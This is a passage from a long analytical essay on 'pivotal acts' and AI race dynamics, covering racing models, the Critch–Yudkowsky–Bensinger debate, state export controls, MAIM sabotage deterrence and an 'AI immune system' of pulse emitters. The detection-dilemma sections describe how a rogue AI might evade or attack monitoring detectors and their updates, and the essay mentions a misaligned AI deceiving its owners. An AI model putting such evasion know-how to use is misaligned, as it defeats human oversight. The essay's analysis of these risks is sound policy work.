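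Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. Winning would then be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.45 (half of 0.9). So the follower would cut its safety, the leader would cut its own in response, and this would continue until the leader's safety fell to 0.4. At that point the follower could overtake only by going below 0.2, which would be worth less than the 0.2 it gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

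More generally, if the gap in capability is Δ, the follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety and *e* is the enmity. The leader's safety therefore ends up at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

Now suppose the follower learns that the leader plans to shut it down for good, and comes to see defeat as no better than disaster. Enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader's own chance of success halves. If enmity had been 0.2 or less, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won.

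The example uses one particular gap. If each team's capability is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
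| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case, and here having more teams does too. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can respond only to the average case. Teams that know they are in a close race cut their precautions the most. Risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. For example, if capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 would face a 42% chance of disaster instead of 67%.

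Enmity can also fall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits to good causes, which is nearly the opposite of a plan to shut the losers down. Suppose enmity is 1, the gap is 0.2, and the losers consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. A promise to give away half the winnings then cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 68%, and a promise of 90% removes it. Developers would have to believe the promise, though, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

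### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues kept the model simple. It has no government, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. There is no uncertainty about how safe a project is, and the teams go straight to the final outcome without months of watching each other.

In other models, expectations about the rival matter more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. When unsafe development carries a 70% chance of disaster, two safe players earn an average of 59 points each, and neither gains by switching. But a player whose rival is unsafe earns about 20 points by being unsafe too, and only about 5 by staying safe. Mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both stable whenever the chance of disaster is between roughly 52% and 92%. In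 that range, safety depends on each player trusting the other to be safe, and a player who discovered that its rival was planning an attack would hardly keep that trust.

The model's most important omission is the risk that remains after a successful AI is built. Other projects might carry on and cause a disaster later, which a pivotal act is supposed to prevent. The model can therefore show how much danger the intention to perform such an act adds, but not how much it prevents.

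*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the disputed case. In its scenario, two equally capable developers decide whether to race, and the first to build a friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development. The post argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive racing, though its author did not check the results carefully. A developer has an incentive to join if its rival is already racing and joining would not add to the risk, because it gains an even chance of control.

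However, the same assumption explains why people want a pivotal act. If five projects each carry an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If the first project succeeds and stops the other four, the risk stays at 10%.

In the earlier example, the plan to act alone cut the chance of getting through the race from 40% to 20%. Let *q* be the chance that some other project later causes a catastrophe if the winner leaves it alone. Humanity then survives with probability 0.4 × (1 − *q*) without the plan and at most 0.2 with it. So even an act that is certain to work is worth planning only if *q* is above 50%. Yudkowsky would put *q* far higher. Critch would too if nobody else did anything, but he expects that somebody else could act.

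### Whether the developer has to do it

Critch largely accepts the premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that some other project probably will cause it if left running. But he says it does not follow that the first group to build safe AGI should destroy the others' hardware, because that conclusion assumes the developer has to do everything itself.

Critch argues that before a company has AGI, it will probably have built other things that surprise people. It could demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Companies could still contribute advice and infrastructure, but Critch argues that no single company needs to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

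The commenter, who had written that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, replied that this is not really a fallacy. People who favour a pivotal act know that governments could in principle step in, but they are much more pessimistic about convincing them. If that pessimism is added as a third premise, the argument is no longer an obvious mistake, and the dispute is about how institutions respond to evidence. Critch's point still matters because the third premise needs its own support. MIRI, for example, later became somewhat less pessimistic about politicians.

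The same commenter thought that urging an attack on laboratories one has little influence over might be "the worst of both worlds", because urging it does damage and probably changes nothing.

Another commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* saw a trade-off between technical and political skill, rather than a choice of one or the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and an all-powerful emperor would need no technical skill, but any realistic plan needs some of both. A shock such as COVID-19 changes officials' priorities, though it doesn't make them cleverer. Rapid approval would have been much easier to get for a vaccine maker that already knew everyone at the US drug regulator and had factories and trial designs ready. Critch liked this suggestion. For AI developers, it implies drafting the rules and getting to know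 the regulators before there is anything alarming to demonstrate.

### Who should hold the switch

Critch does not object to the ability to destroy hardware. What he calls Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. Emergencies would include an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely. Idea B is that AI developers should be the ones planning to build these devices.

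He accepts Idea A because, if somebody has to stop a runaway AI, wrecking its chips is far better than using explosives or brainwashing the public. He rejects Idea B partly because of racing and fear, and partly because invading other people's property is already risky, and using an AGI that might be deceiving its owners makes it riskier. Similarly, a town might want someone to be able to demolish a burning house, but not want to give the explosives to one of several rival builders.

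Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that any AI strong enough to stop every other project would be dangerous. But he draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that people should not encourage a single actor to try to stop the others.

Idea A also has problems. Critch later wrote a post describing a worldwide network of pulse emitters built by many states and companies. In the discussion, Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans easily sound less frightening. Another commenter pointed out that a pulse device would probably need a conventional warhead, so the network would amount to missiles that launch when a computer looks suspicious. That would be a problem if the alarm was false, or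 if the computer was in China or Russia.

These are good questions, and Critch offered the network only as a simplified example. Idea A still needs a very powerful enforcer. Its advantage over Idea B is that this enforcer need not be competing to build AGI.

### A harmless project in an unsafe world

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, disputes Critch's claim that spreading the task over many institutions would be safer. A policy can be safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause harm itself, or in the sense that it makes harm less likely overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but Bensinger says the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a project that never attacks anyone might do no harm itself but fail to stop someone else from destroying the world.

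He also worries about delay. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, so every extra committee either makes them too late or pushes them to cut corners. In the racing model, if such procedures halved the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, with enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%, the same increase as in the example where the follower learned of a plan to shut it down. Sharing decisions with outsiders therefore helps only if it reduces enmity enough to offset the delay to the careful project.

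Bensinger also objects to stigmatizing pivotal acts. Even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, he argues, making the idea disreputable would mean giving up in the cases where it is needed. He thinks disaster is more likely if people cannot discuss such an act openly and then rush into one at the last minute. Another participant put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave about the same odds to a process shared among many actors, and suggested that each side encourage people to take the other's option seriously.

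Even a small chance that a pivotal act will be needed is a reason to keep the option open, but it has to be weighed against the danger of doing so. If there is a 5% chance that only a pivotal act can save humanity, and stigma would rule the act out completely, then stigma would lower the chance of survival by at most 5 percentage points. Stigma would still be worthwhile if it prevented widespread planning that would raise the risk of catastrophe by more than about 5.3 points in the other 95% of cases. Nobody has good estimates of how likely it is that only a pivotal act would work, or of how much planning raises the risk. One commenter also argued that AI safety researchers need good relations with the people who make decisions about AI, and that planning pivotal acts works against this.

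Much of the disagreement goes away if people separate studying an act from intending to carry it out. The harms Critch describes come mainly from AI developers that intend to act and are hiring people for it. A university group that compared ways of disabling chips, and published its doubts, would threaten rivals much less and would meet much of Bensinger's demand for serious public debate. But it would not satisfy someone who expects the need to arise suddenly, because it would not provide a team ready to act.

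### Whether an aligned AI would correct the plan

Another objection, from a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is that a developer's attitude beforehand hardly matters, because developers want or reject a pivotal act only as a means to an end. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it what would be best, and its advice will lead them to drop a bad attack or carry out a necessary one. The commenter added that rivals can predict this, so the original plan should not make them race.

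Another participant replied that the important decisions might come before anyone has such an AI, because institutions might prevent AGI from being built until alignment is solved. The first commenter accepted this possibility but doubted it was feasible.

The objection addresses only some of the harms. The AI's advice might prevent a rash decision at the end, if the AI is aligned and its owners listen, but it cannot undo years of distrust among staff or restore precautions that rivals have already abandoned. Rivals also have to trust that another company's AI will give good advice and that "best" will include what is best for them. An AI that serves its owners' wishes might explain how to carry out the attack with the least resistance. A misaligned AI could be as persuasive as an aligned one, and its owners would have trouble telling them apart.

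### Secret plans, conditional plans and other planners

A project that keeps its plan secret may still frighten its rivals. Critch expects departing employees to reveal the plan, and even if they don't, rivals will guess. Suppose the follower from the earlier example thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader secretly plans to shut it down. Its enmity is then 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 1 weighted by those odds. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 71% whether or not the plan exists, so a leader with no such plan would benefit from a way to prove that.

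The finding that ignorance is safest does not support secrecy here, because it concerns capabilities, not intentions. Even for capabilities, it may not hold in a longer race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a careful pace harder to maintain. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from pointing out mistakes in the plan.

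A conditional plan does less damage. One commenter on Critch's first post suggested that a leading project could deter others by shutting down an AI only if it actively tried to harm many people. Rivals who expected their own AI not to do so would have little to fear. But the plan works only if the leader can stop a dangerous AI after it has started to attack, and Yudkowsky, for one, would not expect the leader to get that chance.

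A developer might also make no preparations but resolve to act if it ever could. It would not need to recruit a hostile team, which would avoid most of the internal harms. But the leading developers do not fully trust one another to use such an opportunity well, and a rival that hears "only if necessary" will wonder who decides what is necessary. If they did have that trust, they would not care who got the opportunity. In the model, enmity between them would then be zero, and they would have no reason to cut precautions.

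Critch's argument is weakest against an enforcer that builds no AI itself. An independent inspectorate's power to disable chips would not make losing the race any worse for a developer. If the inspectorate stopped any project that skipped precautions, skipping them would no longer help anyone win. This would work only if the inspectorate could recognise a missing precaution and developers believed that it treated everyone alike.

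They would have little reason to believe this of a government that backed its own country's AI project. Such a government would frighten its rivals for the same reasons a company would, and it would also have an army.

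## Enforcement by a state or alliance on its own authority

A government that tries to stop other people's AI projects has courts, police, spies and an army, and a democratic one can also claim a mandate from voters. These are major advantages at home. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers check every large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds. A company that thought the decision unfair could presumably go to court, and voters who disliked the policy could elect somebody else.

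A laboratory in Shenzhen could do neither if the American government decided to stop its work.

### An alliance that keeps its lead

Amodei's plan for the rest of the world is a coalition of democracies, a fuller version of the "entente" he proposed in 2024. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. A country three years behind, he thinks, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition would work roughly as follows:

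1. Members share AI chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries.
2. They adopt compatible safety tests and cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
3. They defend each other with AI, including drones and cyberdefences.
4. They share the economic and medical benefits, so that joining becomes more attractive and staying out more costly.
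5. Other countries may join if they meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

Export officials and intelligence services would do most of the monitoring, and the main means of enforcement would be a refusal to sell. The essay does not call for strikes on data centres, though it accepts that tougher rules may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material. Members would be exempt from the embargo and could keep building advanced AI under their own safety tests, so the plan limits who gets dangerous AI more than it limits the AI itself.

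A country on the outside could join, smuggle chips, make its own, or rent computing power abroad. The United States restricted renting in November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), anyone shipping advanced chips now needs an American licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power (equivalent to about 750 H100s or more) to companies based in China or other restricted countries. An Indonesian company that wanted to buy such chips and rent them to a Chinese customer would need the US government's approval, even if Indonesian law allowed the deal.

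Amodei says that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs and that ideally the whole world would join. This is a real difference from an empire. But the founders would set the entry conditions, and the Chinese government could hardly meet the condition on repression without changing how it rules.

The plan treats outsiders very differently from how he proposes to treat Americans. He suggests that Americans facing hostile government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, while the coalition would try to keep comparable AI from its adversaries.

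### Why a race for dominance may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

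Katzke and Futerman find fault with the only three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but the race would be so close that neither side would have time for precautions. Good security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the models, the American lead shrinks, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

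The second danger is loss of control. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interrupt it, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the resulting AI.

The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A race makes this worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, so the public has no say in a project justified as a defense of its freedom.

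Amodei has a partial reply to the third point. He wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and he wants to ban the use of fully autonomous ones inside the country. Such laws could help if they were in force before the AI existed. They would do little to reassure China, since no Chinese court could switch the weapons off.

A coalition could also use its lead to develop AI more slowly, which would weaken the first two objections. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage. But they cite Amodei's earlier hope for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. If the Chinese government read this, it would have trouble believing that the lead was only for safety.

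Whether the rivals can stop racing depends on how they rank the outcomes. Supporters of racing usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and reject in *Against racing to AGI*. Katzke and Futerman see it as a trust dilemma. The numbers in both accounts are only illustrative.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
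|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so racing is better whatever *p* is. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50%.

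Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can influence whether its opponent races, and that winning may not bring complete domination. An alliance that openly intends to stay ahead lowers *p* for both sides, much as a company's plan to shut down its competitors would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

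### Eighteen days in June

The export controls that made Anthropic disable two of its models in 2026 showed on a small scale how a state might control access to AI. The company had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it by letter to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not immediately check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department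 had sent the letter.

The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept very little from an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as ensuring that the model had "alignment" with US interests, which is a very different aim from making it safe for everyone.

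Courts and elections did little to restrain this use of power at the time. The Commerce Department relied on powers over sensitive technology and foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that outsiders could not tell why the government had singled out one company. Some suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

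The order did not distinguish between China and the democracies that Amodei's coalition would need as members. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that a country able to "turn off the switch" from one day to the next would harm both the economies that rely on American AI and the American companies. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, an Indian opinion piece, described control as moving from chips to AI itself.

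Users abroad could still download a Chinese model. No government can switch off a copy running on a user's own computers. National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. An enforcer that cuts off its own customers may therefore drive them to suppliers it cannot control.

The episode is an imperfect test. It concerned the use of finished models for hacking, while an enforcer of non-proliferation would mainly want to stop people from training new ones. A coalition with agreed rules might also have behaved better than one department acting alone. The order was short-lived, too, though this was because an American company negotiated with its own government. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement applied only to those two models,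 so the government could do the same to another laboratory.

### Safety or hegemony

In another essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, said that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry took this as further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who accused Amodei of fearmongering that would disrupt global AI governance.

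These replies treated a chief executive's essay as American policy, but President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared. Chinese officials and state newspapers also have an obvious interest in lifting the chip controls. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who think that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. On that view, almost any American position would count as hegemony.

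However, critics can make this complaint and still accept that the danger is real. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that China issued a new safety framework the same week, warning that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the process that worried Amodei. The state-owned China Daily compared the slowdown proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom Stan cites, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to widen the American lead.

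One answer to Xiang is that chip controls could make Americans more willing to pause, because a leader that slows down loses its advantage unless its rival slows down too. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei called the possibility of China not slowing down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. This argument explains why an American might want the controls, but it gives China no reason to accept a rule that keeps the other side permanently ahead. China's complaint would be reasonable even if every American fear about AI were correct.

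### Deterrence by sabotage

Under the second strategy, no country keeps a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if one country alone had superintelligence, it might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure them. The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The threat is believable for now because data centres are large,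 hot and hard to bury, and security at most laboratories is poor.

Intelligence services would monitor AI projects, perhaps with agreed inspections later. Any state with the means could strike. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks by severity what China might do to an American project, from cyberattacks and covert damage to cables or power supplies, through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country.

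On paper, MAIM is fairer than the alliance because it exempts no country. A country that threatens its rival's project has to expect the same threat against its own. A target could move its data centres underground, spread its training over many sites, threaten to retaliate, or negotiate.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Their argument is persuasive if the targeted project is such a bid. But the attacker decides whether it is, usually on secret evidence, and may have other reasons to disable a competitor's data centre.

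Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or an attack stops it, so it might as well try. Let *G* be the value of winning, *L* the damage from an attack beyond the loss of the project, and *p* the chance that an attack stops the project. Continuing is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so deterrence requires *p* to be above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is a tenth of *G*, the chance of stopping the project has to be above about 91%. If *L* equals *G*, anything above 50% is enough.

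Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country which kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and face escalating attacks as its intentions became obvious. They add that the threats could still push it towards less dangerous research methods. In the formula, this raises *L*. That should work, but a larger *L* means more destructive attacks, so the threat deters best when carrying it out would be most likely to start a war.

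### Misread signals

Intelligence about AI projects will often be wrong. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large projects are attempts to build superintelligence, and that spies flag 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real attempts, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Their remedies are inspections, continuing talks about which activities would provoke an attack, and responses that start mild and escalate. These would help a good deal, but they need much of the cooperation whose absence is the reason for relying on sabotage.

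Delaney objects that a project can grow gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say vague threats can still work, as with American hints that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Timing is harder to settle. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to attack before the recursion began, when the evidence was weakest.

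Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of a successful MAIM. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would end in a larger war.

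MAIM also conflicts with non-proliferation in practice. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests keeping data centres below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor a project and hack it instead of bombing it. But spies who can sabotage a model can often steal it, and a stolen model may spread further. If governments protected their models properly, missiles might be the main threat rivals could still make.

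Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing, but they put more weight on cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja would partly agree, since they see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until countries can verify an agreement.

### Who is left out of the balance

Mutual deterrence prevents either the United States or China from using superintelligence to rule the world alone, as long as each can wreck the other's project. But each would have a strong incentive to find a way to hide or protect its project, and deterrence would fail if either succeeded. The alliance strategy has no comparable check once the alliance is far enough ahead.

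More countries could also sabotage a superintelligence project than could build one. Russia could not win a race to superintelligence, but its hackers and missiles would give it some influence over the winner. Smaller countries might manage a cyberattack, but very few could follow it with anything worse or survive the response.

In practice, then, a country's protection from sabotage would depend on its ability to retaliate. If Brazil started a large AI project, the United States or China could disable it at little risk, and Brazil could do almost nothing in return. The two powers might even find it convenient to cooperate on this. They would have much the same position as they would on the governing council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but without written limits or a hearing for the accused.

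Deterrence offers even less to people inside the two countries. China would threaten an American superintelligence because it endangered China, but would have no reason to object if the American government used weaker AI to watch Americans. The same is true with the countries reversed.

Mutual deterrence therefore mostly divides power between two enforcers and does little to spread it further. Delaney describes the successful outcome as a future shared between the United States and China. That is safer than a future belonging to one of them, but most of the world's people live in neither country and would have no vote in either.

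## Spreading the task over many institutions

Under mutual deterrence, two governments would decide which AI projects survive. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch argues for ending the danger through a pivotal process, in which many states and companies would each do part of the work, so that nobody would have that power.

Critch thinks a process would be safer because it can change the world piecemeal. Nobody would look as if they were about to seize control, so it would not set off the racing and fear that he expects from a laboratory planning to act alone. He concedes that so many actors would be hard to coordinate, and claims only that they have a better chance of succeeding than a single laboratory does.

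### The AI immune system

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would work. Some companies might design the emitters, others build them, and various states install them, but some of these jobs are much easier to share than others.

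Securing the internet is the easiest task to spread out, since thousands of companies already write software and run networks, and each can fix its own. Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten everything to be provably unhackable, even through hardware flaws such as Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems replied that such attacks rarely work outside research papers, because the attacker has to know the exact machine and software, get code onto it, and run that code undisturbed for minutes to days. A satellite that runs only fixed software, on three computers that check each other's results, gives an attacker very few opportunities.

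Installing the emitters is harder to share, because someone has to control them afterwards. If Brazil's government controlled the emitters beside Brazilian data centres, it could use them to stop a private company's runaway AI, but it would leave them off for a project it wanted. If a foreign body controlled them, it could stop that project too, but Brazil would have a weapon on its territory that it could not switch off. Even if 190 countries divided the installation, each would face this choice.

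Whoever triggers the emitters has to act before the AI copies itself to computers out of range, which leaves little time for consultation. A pulse would wreck every machine in the building, including any that a hospital was renting, so someone would have to clean up afterwards and, if the alarm was false, settle who pays the hospital. Technicians would also have to test the emitters and update the software that classifies AIs as rogue. With that access they could quietly disable the network or aim it at somebody else.

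### Vague plans and complicated ones

Yudkowsky thought Critch's wording hid a "world global dictatorship". He asked who would run the emitters, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who refused to cooperate, who would control the drones, and whether anyone was sure the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He wanted the proposal made more specific before he judged it.

The demand for detail was fair, and Yudkowsky's own institute eventually met it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies who inspects, how many chips people may keep and who may attack a violator. Some of these provisions are frightening, as he predicted. But the United States and China can each block the other on the treaty's council, so "dictatorship" is the wrong word for it, though the difference might matter little to a country without a seat.

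Another commenter thought the whole debate depended on whether any pivotal outcome exists that a process could plausibly reach. It is clear why the world would be safe if nobody else had the hardware to build AGI, and how, in principle, an AI could force that outcome. The commenter knew of no equally concrete way to reach it through governments and persuasion. The draft treaty now describes one, so the remaining doubt is whether governments would adopt it.

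Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but did not want people to consider only those. He guessed that something local and "act-like" would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs. He also worried that people would propose Rube Goldberg machines, plans with so many steps and participants that nobody could find the part that saves the world, or notice if it was missing.

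His worry about complexity applies best to plans in which every part has to work. If a plan needs all ten of its institutions to do their jobs, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, it succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Adding institutions helps when any one of them would be enough. For example, the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments could each cut off most of the supply of new advanced chips, so an enforcer that relies on restricting that supply would not need all three to be reliable.

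One participant replied to Bensinger that thinking about pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that add up. They gave the example of a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it worked, and each year won over a fifth of the developers who were still careless, about 10 out of 30 would remain after five years. That is too many if a single one can destroy the world, which is Bensinger's point, but 10 would be much easier for an enforcer to deal with than 30.

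### The detection dilemma

The immune system also has to recognise a rogue AI. People could not watch every computer in the world, so other computers would have to do most of the watching, and a clever AI could attack them. A commenter on Critch's post set out four possibilities, all of them bad:

1. The detectors are imprecise and quick to act, so they shut down computers everywhere.
2. They are imprecise and slow to act, so a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
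3. They are precise and never need updating, which means that somebody got a very hard problem right without testing the detectors on the newest AI.
4. They are precise because somebody keeps updating them, so an attacker can go after the updates or the people who write them.

The rarity of rogue AIs makes the first two problems worse. Suppose the network checks each of 10,000 data centres once an hour, or about 88 million checks a year. Even if only one check in a million raised a false alarm, there would be about 88 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce this number but let more rogue AIs through.

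The engineer who had dismissed Rowhammer sketched a system that would be hard to hack. A group of computers reads the internet traffic. Each can send only short alerts in a fixed format, through a separate simple device, to a central computer with no outside connection. Each also sends a signal 100 times a second to show it is still running. People review every alert before anything fires. An attacker who took over one of these computers might send a false alert or suppress a real one, but could not get any further.

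This design solves only part of the fourth problem. It doesn't help if the detector simply misses things, and the engineer said that a system with a high enough error rate might not be worth building, whether or not it was hacked. The engineer also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour. From outside, a rogue AI might look like a human hacker, an intelligence service, or a researcher testing somebody's security.

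Software updates also tend to concentrate control again. Fifty countries might own their own emitters, but if they all took their detection software from one supplier, that supplier could blind or trigger the whole network with an update. An honest supplier could also cause a widespread failure by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Using several different detectors would make such a failure less likely to spread, but it would give an attacker more suppliers to choose from.

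The dilemma is milder for an enforcer that looks for chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips gives off heat whatever software it runs, and inspectors don't need to keep relearning what a chip looks like. This is a good reason to regulate hardware for as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it.

### Sharing the work and sharing the decision

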